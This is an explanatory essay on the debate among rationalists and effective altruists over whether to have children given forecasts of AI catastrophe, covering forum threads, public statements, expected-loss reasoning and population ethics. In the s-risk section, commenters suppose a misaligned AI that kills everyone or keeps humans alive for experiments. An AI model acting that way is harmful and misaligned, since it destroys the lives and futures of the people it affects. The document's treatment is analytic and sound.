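# Should people who expect an AI catastrophe have children? The debate among rationalists and effective altruists

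## How the question arose and who has asked it

Some people who want children believe that advanced AI may soon kill everyone. Since 2022 they have debated in public whether they should still have children. Most of the debate has taken place in two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum for discussing how to reason well and the risks of AI. Effective altruists, who meet mainly on the EA Forum, try to find and do what helps others most, and many of them have concluded that this means preventing an AI catastrophe.

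LessWrong members were already debating parenthood in October 2013, when they discussed the philosopher Stuart Rachels's argument that having children is immoral. Raising a child costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, he argued, and the money would do far more good as famine relief. A later exchange was about whether having children would get in the way of people's work on reducing the risk of human extinction. Rachels assumes that the child will have an ordinary life and that the people harmed are those the money could have helped. By the end of 2022, some members doubted that a child born then would live to grow up.

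### Two estimates

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to advanced AI killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's future. Their timelines are their estimate of how soon AI that could transform or end human life will arrive. Many people tie that date to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

Both estimates vary widely, even among people who have read the same arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned the AI industry about extinction for some twenty years, is at one extreme. In 2023 a member of the EA Forum put Yudkowsky's p(doom) above 99 percent if AI development went on as usual, and their own below 20 percent.

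For a prospective parent the two estimates bear on different things. The first gives the chance that AI would cut the child's life short, the second the age at which it would happen. Take two couples who both put p(doom) at 20 percent. One expects AGI in five years and the other in forty. If the worst comes, and comes soon after AGI, the first couple's child dies at about five, while the second couple's dies at about forty, with a whole childhood lived and perhaps a family started. Now suppose instead that both couples expect AGI in ten years, but one puts p(doom) at 2 percent and the other at 90. Either child reaches ten. The first couple can more or less count on a grown-up son or daughter and the second can more or less count on not having one. (This simplifies a little, since p(doom) also covers futures that AI ruins without killing everybody.)

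An annual risk combines the two estimates into the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. At a constant annual risk of 1 percent, a newborn has about an 83 percent chance of reaching eighteen without a catastrophe (0.99^18). At 5 percent, the chance is about 40 percent. Real forecasts rarely spread the risk so evenly, and someone with short timelines will put most of it in a few years.

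### The first threads

At the end of 2022 a LessWrong user asked whether the AI timeline was too short to have children. The user had wanted children throughout adulthood, and until shortly before then had set the forecasts aside by reasoning that nobody knows how likely doom is, but a person's decisions matter only in the futures where people survive. On this view, one should plan for those futures, which the user called the "long path", and have children just in case.

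The reasoning works well enough for a pension, because the saver loses fairly little if the pension never pays out. But a child also exists in the futures that the plan leaves out, and the user was asking about those futures. The user asked whether the children would suffer if AI killed everyone, and whether it would be the parent's fault for having them while knowing of the danger. The user also asked how a parent could look at them and not be in mourning from the first day, and whether, even if their short lives were happy, the happiness would be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning".

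The fear that children would suffer is separate from the fear that they would die. Its most extreme form is the fear of what people who study AI risk call an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an enormous scale, as distinct from a risk of extinction. The question about fault comes close to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or usually wrong, to bring a new person into existence. But the user was not an antinatalist and asked only because of the forecast.

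One commenter upvoted the post without accepting its premises or conclusions, explaining that despair comes with living in a community where some people are very vocal about short timelines. Members heard such forecasts constantly, often from people they respected, which may partly explain why the question came up on LessWrong years earlier than elsewhere.

On the EA Forum, people discussed how shorter AI timelines were affecting their lives, including their plans for pensions, house purchases and children. One parent had put off having a second child indefinitely, though both partners wanted one. The parent attributed this to their timelines, which had been thirty years in 2019 and shortened sharply in 2020, and did not mention any change in p(doom).

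### Yudkowsky's op-ed and his later post

On March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky published an op-ed in TIME responding to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought six months was far too short. He believed alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or humanity intend, was far behind the growth in their capabilities. He also argued that humanity would have to succeed on the "first really critical try", since nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

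As part of this argument, he printed an email from his partner saying that her daughter had lost a tooth. He wrote that insiders were now talking about the grief of seeing a daughter lose a tooth and thinking she is "not going to get a chance to grow up". He believed this meant the time for "playing political chess" over a six-month pause had passed.

He demanded an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a readiness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Near the end, he wrote that if governments adopted such a policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened and that the girl might live. He also warned policymakers that if they did only what was politically easy, their own children would die too.

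Children appear in the op-ed, then, as a reason to stop building AI. Yudkowsky gave no advice in it about having them. A reader can guess from his forecast what he might think of a new baby, but it would be a guess, and he and his partner were grieving for a child who was already there. (Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes on AI, did give advice on having children, but he published it before the op-ed and so was not replying to it.)

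Someone who worked full-time on the risk of AI catastrophe objected to the passage on LessWrong. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had described the partner of one insider, whose own views were at the "absolute extreme end" of what insiders think, and that a typical reader of the magazine could easily conclude that people in the field generally talked this way. Another commenter answered that the passage probably left the public better informed, because most people had no idea how seriously experts took the danger. This commenter guessed that most of the people building AGI, weighted by how much each contributes, would put the chance that it kills everyone above 5 percent. The commenter had also felt the same grief about their daughter for about two years, since coming to expect AGI sooner.

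This reply does not answer the objection. A researcher can take a 5 percent chance very seriously and still expect a daughter to grow up, so the guess about AGI builders, even if right, does not show that the email is typical of them. The second parent's testimony does show that the household in the op-ed was not the only one, though neither commenter could say how many others there were.

In December 2023 Yudkowsky brought up birth years again in a post on X. He asked when the last person was born who would grow up to be employable at intellectual labor, and suggested 2016 or 2020. The post led another LessWrong user to ask whether people would have a baby in 2024.

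This worry differed from the one in the first thread. A child might live to ninety and still never find paid work that calls for thinking, so the user's post concerns timelines and would matter even to a reader whose p(doom) was zero. The user listed unemployment and international conflict along with extinction, and asked how much a would-be parent's age should count, what to do if waiting several years was not an option, and how to discuss the subject with somebody who had never heard of the topics on LessWrong. One member objected that the user had offered no evidence for superintelligence within thirty years except Yudkowsky's post. Another replied that most people on the site had formed their views on timelines long ago, and that a question about babies need not reopen them. Like the op-ed, Yudkowsky's post made no recommendation about having a child.

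People who already had children also took up the question. Julia Wise, a member of the effective altruism community, wrote in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) that the way children prepare for adult life would very likely change a great deal within her own children's lifetimes. She admitted that she might be wrong about this or its timing, and did not want to be "a crackpot" who left her children unprepared for a fairly normal future. She pointed out that people facing many awful prospects have asked whether it is fair to children to bring them into the world. A friend's parents had asked their priest this in the 1980s.

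### Company leaders and the press in 2026

For the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the directors Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell asked leaders of the largest AI companies whether it was still safe to have children. Business Insider reported the answers on March 30, 2026, and Yoonseo Lee relayed them for the news site DigitalToday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called having children a wonderful idea. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said "I think it's a great time to have a kid", according to an extract in Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have kids*, and added that she would probably have another. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he found parenthood exciting and overwhelming, and was not worried about children growing up in a world with AI.

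Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more guarded. Lee reports that he said there was too much uncertainty and people should just do what they were going to do anyway, though he conceded that this was not a satisfying answer.

His is the only one of the four reported answers based on the uncertainty of the future. Hassabis and Daniela Amodei praised parenthood. Altman talked about growing up alongside AI, which assumes that the child will reach adulthood. Fortune (2025) had earlier quoted him making a similar point on a podcast, that his children would never be smarter than AI but would become far more capable than his own generation. His interview for the film may well predate the birth of his first child in February 2025, since he was still reading about how to raise a child and hoping to do a good job. All four help run companies that are building AI, so their cheerfulness is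 weak evidence about the danger, though any of them who have children have accepted the same risk for their own families.

By September, the worry had spread to parents with no tie to either forum. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies put the odds of AI killing every human within ten years at more than one in ten. News organizations around the world reported the estimate. It covers a fixed period, unlike a bare p(doom), so a parent can work out that a baby born that month would be under ten throughout it.

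*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas 2026), a CNN report, begins with Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington who had left the Brookings Institution to start an organization concerned with AI's effects on jobs. Kinder was walking home from the school run when she saw warnings about AI on social media and stopped in the street. She knew the policy debates well, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

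Kalaycı (2026), in *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor*, a Turkish account of the same story, relates that Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change and similar dangers before deciding to become a parent. Superintelligent machines were not among her concerns when her son was born, three and a half years before the report. Now she fears them constantly and feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage. Other mothers looked for support online as they reconsidered their decision to have children. The question came too late to guide their choice, and some turned to politics instead. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to press her representatives for a halt to AI development, and Kinder proposed an organization called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk.

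Many Americans now tell pollsters that they fear an AI catastrophe. According to SmarterArticles, 53 percent of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News in October 2025 said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. Kalaycı mentions a newer poll in which 64 percent of Americans believed that AI could pose a serious threat to humanity's existence. A person can think a threat is serious without thinking disaster is likely, so the two results do not show an eleven-point rise.

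The two results also don't show how many people have put off or given up having a child because of AI. People can say a catastrophe is likely without acting on that belief. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of those who had used AI chatbots also called them at least somewhat helpful. A survey of family plans would have to separate AI from money, housing, health and other reasons for waiting. It would also have to ask when people began to fear AI, because Black was already worried about the future before she had her son, but her worry then was about the climate.

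## How much weight to give the forecast

A prospective parent who takes the AI forecasts seriously still has to decide whether the forecasts should affect an irreversible choice. Much of the debate refers to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, published on March 1, 2023. Mowshowitz thought that AGI, if it came reasonably soon, would very likely wipe out everything of value. He still told worried readers to save for retirement and avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and he said it made sense to try for children. His central claim was that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone with a very high p(doom) who expects catastrophe relatively soon.

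### The argument for a normal life

Mowshowitz thinks that people who believe in the danger rarely react to it well. Many put it out of their minds, which he considers a fairly minor mistake because it at least spares them despair and financial ruin. Others overreact. He had seen people give up their fallback options because of confident predictions that then failed, and thought they had largely got their confidence from one another. So he tells anyone facing a major decision to form their own forecast rather than adopt his or their friends'.

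His first reason for living normally is that a normal future could still happen. Someone who hasn't prepared for one will feel the stress long before it arrives, and so will the people who love them. That person will also find it harder to admit the mistake once it has serious consequences. Living as if there were no tomorrow doesn't make up for this. It can be fun for a week or even a month, he writes, but not for years, and even people who expect doom within the decade have years to get through.

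He applies this to debt. Suppose someone takes out a loan in 2023 that is due in 2033, expecting the world to end first. If they mean to repay it should they be wrong, they have to prepare for that now, so they gain very little by borrowing. As Mowshowitz understood Yudkowsky's view, AGI would almost certainly kill everyone and would very probably arrive by 2050, but could come at any time before then. Even on that view, the borrower might well be alive when the loan is due.

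A similar calculation works for a baby. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time from 2023 to 2050, a child born in 2023 would have a one in three chance of turning eighteen before it arrived. Those odds are terrible by ordinary standards, but a parent could hardly ignore a one in three chance that their child will grow up.

Someone who decides against having a child they want because of the forecast loses a great deal if the future is normal, and gains some money and free time in the years that are left if it is not. Mowshowitz warns against this kind of trade. He adds that children give their parents hope and something to protect, and that they interfere with creative work less than people fear, because nobody can do it all day. He would reconsider only for a very small number of people working on AI risk. Most of these reasons concern the adult, so someone could accept them all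 and still worry about the child.

### Planning for the futures one can affect

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens and is married to Julia Wise, chose much the same way of life for different reasons. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he wrote that he expected AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He planned for them at work but mostly ignored them at home. He saved for retirement, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raised his children "in what is essentially preparation for the world of the recent past".

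He reasoned that extremely capable AI would probably turn out either very well or very badly. If everyone ended up rich or dead, how wisely he had saved or raised his children would hardly matter. His personal choices would matter most if AI changed the world no more than the internet did, so he plans for that case.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave similar advice to young LessWrong readers in *You will be OK*. He wrote that if people cannot influence the probability X of doom, they should concentrate on the remaining 1−X. Where they have some control over a risk, as with traffic accidents, they should take sensible precautions and then stop thinking about it. He did not believe AI would make it senseless to raise a family.

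Both arguments set aside the futures that a person cannot control. Like the "long path" in the first LessWrong thread, they therefore leave out futures in which a child would also exist. Kaufman's reasoning suits the upbringing of children who already exist, since preparing them for a normal world does little harm if the world turns out otherwise, but it does not settle whether to have a child. He seems to have noticed this, because he listed having children among the decisions that AI might reasonably change. He wrote that if he were considering another child, he would ask how much of the wish came from distant hopes, such as seeing the child grow up or having grandchildren.

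A commenter told Barak that the uncertainty itself frightened young people. Laypeople usually trust the experts, but experts as distinguished as Barak make wildly different predictions about AI. People therefore have to reach their own view, and most are not equipped to. Mowshowitz's advice to form one's own forecast has the same difficulty.

### Discounts and false alarms

One writer on the EA Forum discounted the forecast, starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10 percent existential risk from AI this century. Ord said he could be off by a factor of three either way. The writer divides other people's elaborate forecasts by at least five because broad predictions about the future often fail. Dividing Ord's estimate by five leaves 2 percent, somewhat above an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash (about 1 percent) or of an opioid overdose (about 1.5 percent).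 The writer knew people who had died of overdoses, and did not think their parents should have worried about heroin when deciding whether to have a child.

One commenter noted that this argument supports a lower forecast but doesn't help people with a high one decide what to do. Dividing the forecast also assumes that catastrophe is the elaborate prediction. Mowshowitz thinks AGI will kill everyone unless people solve several extremely difficult problems in time, so on his view survival is the elaborate prediction. Dividing a 10 percent chance of survival by five would raise p(doom) to 98 percent. The writer conceded that the rule cannot apply to every outcome at once. The comparison with car crashes also leaves out age, because crash deaths are spread over a lifetime, while someone with short timelines expects the danger to come in childhood.

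Mowshowitz mentions religious believers who expected Judgment Day, often on a particular date, and who often made poor decisions even given what they believed. Their example is a good reason for prospective parents to ask where their own confidence came from, but it is weak evidence about AI, because a failed prediction based on scripture has no bearing on what AI will do.

Climate change is a closer comparison, since some people have given up on having children because of it. In *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that they were mistaken about the science. Most climate scientists expect severe damage but not the end of civilization, and he expected life in rich countries to continue much as before. His main argument does not apply to AI, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus that everyone will survive.

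Alexander also asked what would follow if the scientists had a 1 percent chance of being wrong. He pointed out that everyone born since the Second World War had parents who accepted a risk of nuclear war that was probably much higher at times. He is grateful that his parents did, and concludes that having children at a 1 percent risk of apocalypse is fine. Many forecasts about AI put the risk at 10 percent or more. The world's survival of the Cold War also does not show that the risk was small, because people can only look back on it if they survived.

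Alexander writes in the same essay that five hundred years ago an average child had about a 40 percent chance of dying of disease before age five, which is closer to the grimmer AI forecasts. People had children anyway, though they had far less choice and could hope that if one child died, a sibling would live.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise drew a more modest lesson from the nuclear precedent. She quoted C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb was coming, it should find people "doing sensible and human things", including bathing the children. She found this useful but thought it gave too little weight to trying hard to prevent such futures. Lewis's advice is about how to live under a threat and does not depend on the threat being small.

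### What has changed since 2023

Mowshowitz gave two reasons life might stay fairly normal. Developers might run out of training data and ways to improve their systems, or regulation and other barriers might keep AI from affecting much of life or the economy. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he no longer endorsed quite everything in it, but that its core messages still seemed true and it should probably be updated for 2025. Readers pressed for the update. One had meant to send the post to someone who had just been shaken by the news about AI, but found that even the opening no longer seemed to apply. This reader now thought that AI progress stalling, or such barriers limiting its effects, was less likely than world leaders waking up and adopting "a halfway sensible solution".

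In *AI Tweets* (August 2026), Kaufman wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development. He advised most people to plan on being able to contribute productively for one to three more years.

Regulation may still slow the spread of AI through the economy without necessarily slowing the technology itself. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between human-level AI, which could take over 90 percent of knowledge work, and superhuman AI, which clearly surpasses the best human minds in 90 percent of fields. He gives even odds that the gap will last less than four years, and in most of the futures he predicts, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading. He also gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will last ten years or more, in which case a child born when human-level AI arrived would be at least ten before superhuman AI existed.

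Kaufman's own odds have changed a lot. In 2024 he gave about a 10 percent chance that AI, war or some other major event would make everything weird by 2026. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) he gave about a 55 percent chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. He split the 55 percent into 10 percent for futures so bad that neither he nor his readers would be alive, 10 percent for very good ones, and 35 percent for strange ones in between. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers.

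If a 10 percent risk every two years continued indefinitely, a newborn would have about a 39 percent chance of reaching eighteen (0.9^9). But Kaufman also thinks AI probably won't kill everyone, because he expects many people to work very hard to prevent it. To hold both views, he has to expect the danger to shrink after the next few years. A parent who relies on a forecast like his therefore needs to know what the forecaster expects after that period.

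Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a close ally of Yudkowsky, is much more pessimistic. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Soares thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within ten years, although he does not consider it inevitable. If he is right, a baby born today will probably not live to be ten.

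So Mowshowitz's first reason, that a normal future could still happen, is weaker than when he wrote. His point about the misery of living without a future has weakened less, though it also has less force for someone who expects only three more years.

### Why a child is not like a pension

Soares's remark about retirement, which made the headline, is poor evidence that recent AI progress changed his behaviour. He told an interviewer that he had not contributed to his account for a decade, so he made that choice long before current systems existed.

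As an older example, Mowshowitz wrote that RAND Corporation employees who planned nuclear strategy famously did not save for retirement because they did not expect to live long enough to need the money. One reader looked for a source and found none, but the story is true of at least one analyst, according to a profile on the history site Bunk. Daniel Ellsberg, who lived to be ninety-two, did not bother to pay into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because he doubted that he and his colleagues would succeed in saving the world.

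Kaufman came to the same decision only recently. In 2025 he and Wise gave away 81 percent of their income. They drew $72,000 from their ordinary savings to do so, but still paid about $51,000 into retirement accounts. By May 2026 he thought they should stop the retirement payments. He reasoned that long-term savings would be mostly useless if AI went very badly and unnecessary if it went very well, and he thought the chance of a basically normal world was getting "pretty small". The couple could afford to be wrong, since he estimated they would have about a million dollars left after paying off their house. He warned other people not to live in a way that would leave them destitute if the change took longer.

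A reader who agrees with Mowshowitz about pensions need not draw the same conclusion about children. Savings are useful only if the saver lives to need them, but a child's life has value from the start, to both the child and the parents, even if it is cut short. If AI goes well, a pension would be unnecessary, but a child would be there to enjoy the new world. One LessWrong commenter complained that Mowshowitz kept conflating how soon AI would transform the world with how certain it was to end badly. An early transformation would make saving for a pension pointless whether it went well or badly, but the difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to have a child.

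Decisions about saving are also easier to reverse than decisions about children. Mowshowitz pointed out that an American who empties a retirement account early pays a 10 percent penalty plus tax and waits about a week for the money. People can't reverse the decision to have a child, and they eventually become too old to reverse the decision not to have one.

### The cost of each error

When a reader asked about the personal loss from being wrong, Mowshowitz called it a key consideration, along with the value of being right and the probability of each, but gave no figures. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe comes early enough to cut the child's life badly short. Let F be the loss from forgoing a wanted child when no catastrophe comes, and H the loss from having one when it does. The expected loss is (1−p) × F for a couple who forgo the child and p × H for a couple who go ahead. A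 couple should forgo the child because of the forecast only if p × H is larger, that is, when p is greater than F/(F+H).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, so the couple would forgo the child on Soares's forecast but not on a forecast of 10 percent. If forgoing the child is three times as bad as having one who dies young, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If having a child who dies young is nine times as bad as forgoing the child, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and many people in this debate have forecasts above that.

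If a couple forgo children because of a wrong forecast, they lose decades of family life and may not discover the error until they are too old to have children. One LessWrong commenter had decided against children to avoid seeing them die early, and wrote of how much they would have loved healthy children who would outlive them. If the forecast is wrong, the commenter has given up the chance to have such children.

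H includes the parents' dread before the catastrophe, but no mourning afterwards if it kills everyone. The rest of H depends on whether a short life harms the child. Mowshowitz would rather exist for a while than never exist, and anyone who agrees with him may well put H below zero. In that case, no value of p is a reason for the couple not to have children.

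## Whether it would be fair to the child

Mowshowitz says he would rather exist for a bit than never exist, which is a claim about what a life is worth to the person living it. Most people who defend having children despite the risk from AI agree with him. Their opponents reply that the parents are choosing a risk that the child will bear.

### Whether a short life can be a good one

The user who started the first LessWrong thread thought the joy of childhood was inseparable from hope for the future. Several people who replied thought this was wrong about children. The parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. Another commenter, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years and shared its pessimism, was offended on behalf of young children and thought the user was treating their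 everyday experience as something less than an adult's.

A third commenter wrote that a happy child's death in five years would be sad but wouldn't cancel the child's happiness now. Others argued that every life ends, so if an ending made happiness false, nobody's would be real. That argument doesn't fully answer the user, who was worried about lives that end before they have properly started and said that an adult who died now would at least have had a chance at a fulfilling life.

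In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise finds it "pretty clear" that a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person than never being born. She is unsure about babies, but thinks most children are having a good time by about age one, so that even five or ten years would be well worth having. She admits that the data on children's happiness are poor, because it is hard to know what their answers mean. She relies partly on the finding that happiness follows a U-shaped curve over a lifetime, with children at one of the high ends. Commenters objected that in other analyses happiness just declines with age, though if that is right, the young are still the happiest.

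Some parents asked their children. In the thread about Yudkowsky's post on birth years, one parent reported that two children, aged nine and seven, were very glad to exist even if the world ended within the next few years. Wise's older children gave her much the same answer. (They may be the same children, so the two reports should perhaps count as one.)

The answers suggest that a nine-year-old can find life good without counting on reaching twenty. But the children were answering their own parents about a disaster they could hardly picture, and a happy child was unlikely to say anything else. Children who were never conceived cannot be asked, and they do not exist to regret missing out. So the testimony shows that existing can be good for someone, but not that a couple who decide against having a child deprive anyone.

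One commenter on Wise's essay, by contrast, wished never to have been born and said that millions of people felt the same. Someone replied that billions do not. This suggests that a child would probably be glad to have been born, but those who are not never agreed to take that risk. Another commenter acknowledged that nobody can consent to being born, but said that much of parenting also happens without the child's consent, and thought a parent could only apologize to a child who regretted being born.

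### The case against

One LessWrong commenter called having a child "basically a freeroll", a gambler's term for a bet that can win but cannot lose. The commenter argued that the child will grow up in a utopia if people solve alignment, and that if they fail and AI quickly kills everyone, it will make no difference whether anyone had children. Someone replied that it might matter to the child that they are going to die.

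The reply is correct. The bet has no downside only if dying does not harm the child, and people ordinarily believe that it does. The commenter who decided against having children because they would die early was relying on that belief.

An antinatalist on LessWrong argued more harshly that any child might die of cancer at ten, but nobody knowingly creates a child who will, however badly they want one. The antinatalist asked readers to imagine telling a child that their parents had never expected them to learn to drive or have a first kiss, and said the child would feel like the victim of a cruel joke.

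One person answered that they would still want their parents to have had them, even if the parents had known their child would die at ten. Another thought the comparison with cancer was misleading, because a child with cancer dies while other children go on living. In an extinction, the child has about as much time as everyone else born that day. This removes the unfairness between children, and perhaps some of the loneliness, but a ten-year-old who might have lived to eighty still loses seventy years.

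It is less clear that the parents are responsible for that loss. They never had eighty safe years to give. If AI kills the child, the people who built it took those years, and what the parents did was go ahead knowing that this might happen. A commenter in the first thread made roughly this argument: parents have always known that their children might suffer and would eventually die. But there is a difference between a remote possibility and an expectation, and a parent whose p(doom) is 90 percent has an expectation. (The same commenter guessed that in most such scenarios AI would kill everyone quickly. If so, the dying itself would add little to the harm.)

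Another antinatalist, who was also a transhumanist and hoped that technology would take people beyond the natural human condition, argued only for delay. The commenter had written in 2012 that humanity was gaining new powers and should hold off creating people until it had a better idea of what existence could offer. By the time of the later thread, the commenter expected superintelligence within five years.

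If a couple wait five years to conceive, they will have a different child, because the egg and sperm will be different. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The later child may be luckier, but the child they would otherwise have had will never exist. Waiting is a kindness to that child only if the child's existence would have been bad for him or her.

### People who never exist

The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody.

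| | The child exists | The child never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, because it involves no pain and the absent pleasure deprives nobody. He compares a person who often falls ill but recovers quickly with one who never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for the first person, but the second is no worse off without it.

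The analogy is weak, because quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy for illness, while pleasure is worth having even for someone who is not in pain. Some philosophers accept Benatar's four claims but reject his conclusion. Something good is normally better than something that is merely not bad, so the pleasures of existence should count in its favor. Whether a life is worth starting would then depend on how much pleasure and pain it contains.

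A different objection is that existence cannot be compared with non-existence. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* argues that to be worse off is to be in a worse state than some alternative, and nobody can be in the state of not existing, so coming into existence can never make anyone worse off and can never be a harm. Benatar replies that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to appreciate it. But if it is good for the person who would have suffered, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure is not equally bad for the person who would have enjoyed it.

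Benatar's argument applies just as well to a child born into perfect safety. A couple who would have had a child if not for the AI forecast need a reason that counts against a life of ten years but not against one of eighty, and Benatar doesn't give one.

Many more people accept a milder view, which Jake Earl divides into two claims in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*. There is a strong moral reason not to create a person who would be miserable, but no moral reason to create a person just because they would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this pair of claims in the 1960s, and Jeff McMahan named it "the Asymmetry" in 1981. Narveson thought duties are owed to particular people. A miserable child has a complaint against the parents, but if a couple decide not to have a happy child, nobody exists to complain. The view also fits ordinary opinion, since most people,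 as McMahan observes in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, do not think they are obliged to have children just because the children's lives would be worth living.

A couple worried about AI may expect that their child would be happy and then die at ten. Under the Asymmetry, that life gives them no strong reason against having the child, because it would not be miserable. Its happiness gives them no reason in favour either. As far as the child is concerned, they may decide according to their own wishes.

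McMahan doubts that the Asymmetry can be justified. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, he reasons that if being caused to exist is bad for miserable people, it must be good for people who are well off, so there should be a moral reason to create well-off people. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009), he argues that the Asymmetry depends on an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value. Nearly every life contains some pain, so anyone who thinks it acceptable to start an ordinary life must let the good parts make up for the bad ones. They must then explain why the same good parts give no reason to start that life.

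In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) defends his own view that there is a moral reason to create someone whose life would be well worth living. Such a person receives what he calls a noncomparative benefit. Existence is good for them, but it isn't better for them than never existing, because then there would be no one to be worse off. It follows, he says, that never existing would not have been bad for anyone. On this view, the children who told their parents they were glad to exist can be right, and a couple who have no children still harm nobody.

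He acknowledges that this raises problems, such as how to weigh the benefit of existing against benefits to people who already exist. One compromise is that there is a reason to create happy people, but a weaker one than the reason not to create equally unhappy people. On this view, having children is generally permissible, though a chance of misery counts for more than an equal chance of happiness.

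### Futures worse than death

The arguments so far assume that the worst that could happen to the child is an early death. Wise acknowledges making the same assumption. She said she had not properly thought through the ethics of a dystopia or a "torture scenario", and advised undecided readers to think about it more.

One reader of Mowshowitz's advice was very averse to having children, for fear of creating a being that "may suffer unimaginably". The reader accepted that a child might instead live for billions of years in utopia, but considered the chance of an s-risk high enough to matter. The reader also said that several people who had studied s-risks thought them about as likely as extinction.

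Other readers disagreed about the odds. One was surprised that so many people agreed with the comment, since people on LessWrong generally thought it very unlikely that humans alive today would suffer maximally. This reader noted that discussions of s-risk tend to be about other victims, such as "suffering subroutines" (computer processes that can suffer). Someone else replied that a misaligned AI might keep people alive, or keep copies of them, because doing so would take very few resources and the AI might find experiments on them slightly more valuable than their deaths.

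When asked for sources, the first reader cited a 2017 talk in which Max Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, and an interview with the s-risk researcher Kaj Sotala. Sotala said some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction, but that this depended on a lot of assumptions. In the same reply, the reader conceded that people define s-risks so differently that their estimates are hard to compare. By common definitions, a thousand copies of the present Earth would be an s-risk, because they would contain a thousand times as much suffering. Spreading wild animals to other planets would also be an s-risk, because their suffering would spread with them.

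That concession matters a great deal to a prospective parent. A child born on one of the thousand Earths would have an ordinary life. To estimate the danger to their own child, parents have to multiply the probability of an s-risk by the probability that living humans would be among its victims. Daniel's argument concerns the first probability, while the readers were disagreeing about the second. If keeping people alive takes few resources and an AI has some use for them in experiments, it might keep them alive to suffer, but that doesn't mean it probably would.

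A small chance of suffering could be decisive if the suffering were bad enough, but parents who count that chance also have to count a small chance of the billions of years in utopia. Most people who take s-risks seriously think a very good future is possible too. The objection is more convincing to someone who accepts the Asymmetry, since possible misery is then a reason against having the child and possible bliss is no reason in favour. Benatar also argued, separately from his table, that parents should not gamble with their children's lives when serious suffering is possible. People who find that persuasive do not need a high estimate of s-risk to decide against having a child.

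A child might also face a milder disappointment, living a long time in a world where human thinking is no longer useful. One commenter compared this with the possibility, which every parent already accepts, that a child will have an intellectual disability. The commenter thought that someone who would love that child is ready for one who is less clever than the machines.

### The odds of growing up

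As an illustration, if a child faced a constant 5 percent risk each year of dying in an AI catastrophe, and no other risk of death, the child would have a 95 percent chance of completing the first year, about a 90 percent chance of completing the second (0.95²), and about a 40 percent chance of completing the eighteenth. Adding all eighteen chances gives the expected number of complete years of childhood, about 11.5 out of 18.

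Five percent a year is a gloomy assumption. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher. At 5 percent a year, the total risk passes 20 percent during the child's fifth year. At 1 percent a year the child can expect about 16.4 of the eighteen years, and at 20 percent a year only about four.

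People who accept these numbers can still disagree about whether having the child would be fair. Someone who thinks a happy year is good whenever it comes will count the eleven and a half good years in favor of having the child, while someone who thinks it wrong to start a life that will probably end in childhood will object to the 60 percent chance of dying before eighteen.

A commenter in *How can I look at my children and not already be mourning* asked the worried user whether they wouldn't still have had children in "the dark times", when a child had less than an even chance of reaching adulthood. In another thread, a commenter wrote that about half of all children ever born died before fifteen, so if such odds were a good reason not to have children, nobody should have had any until industrial times.

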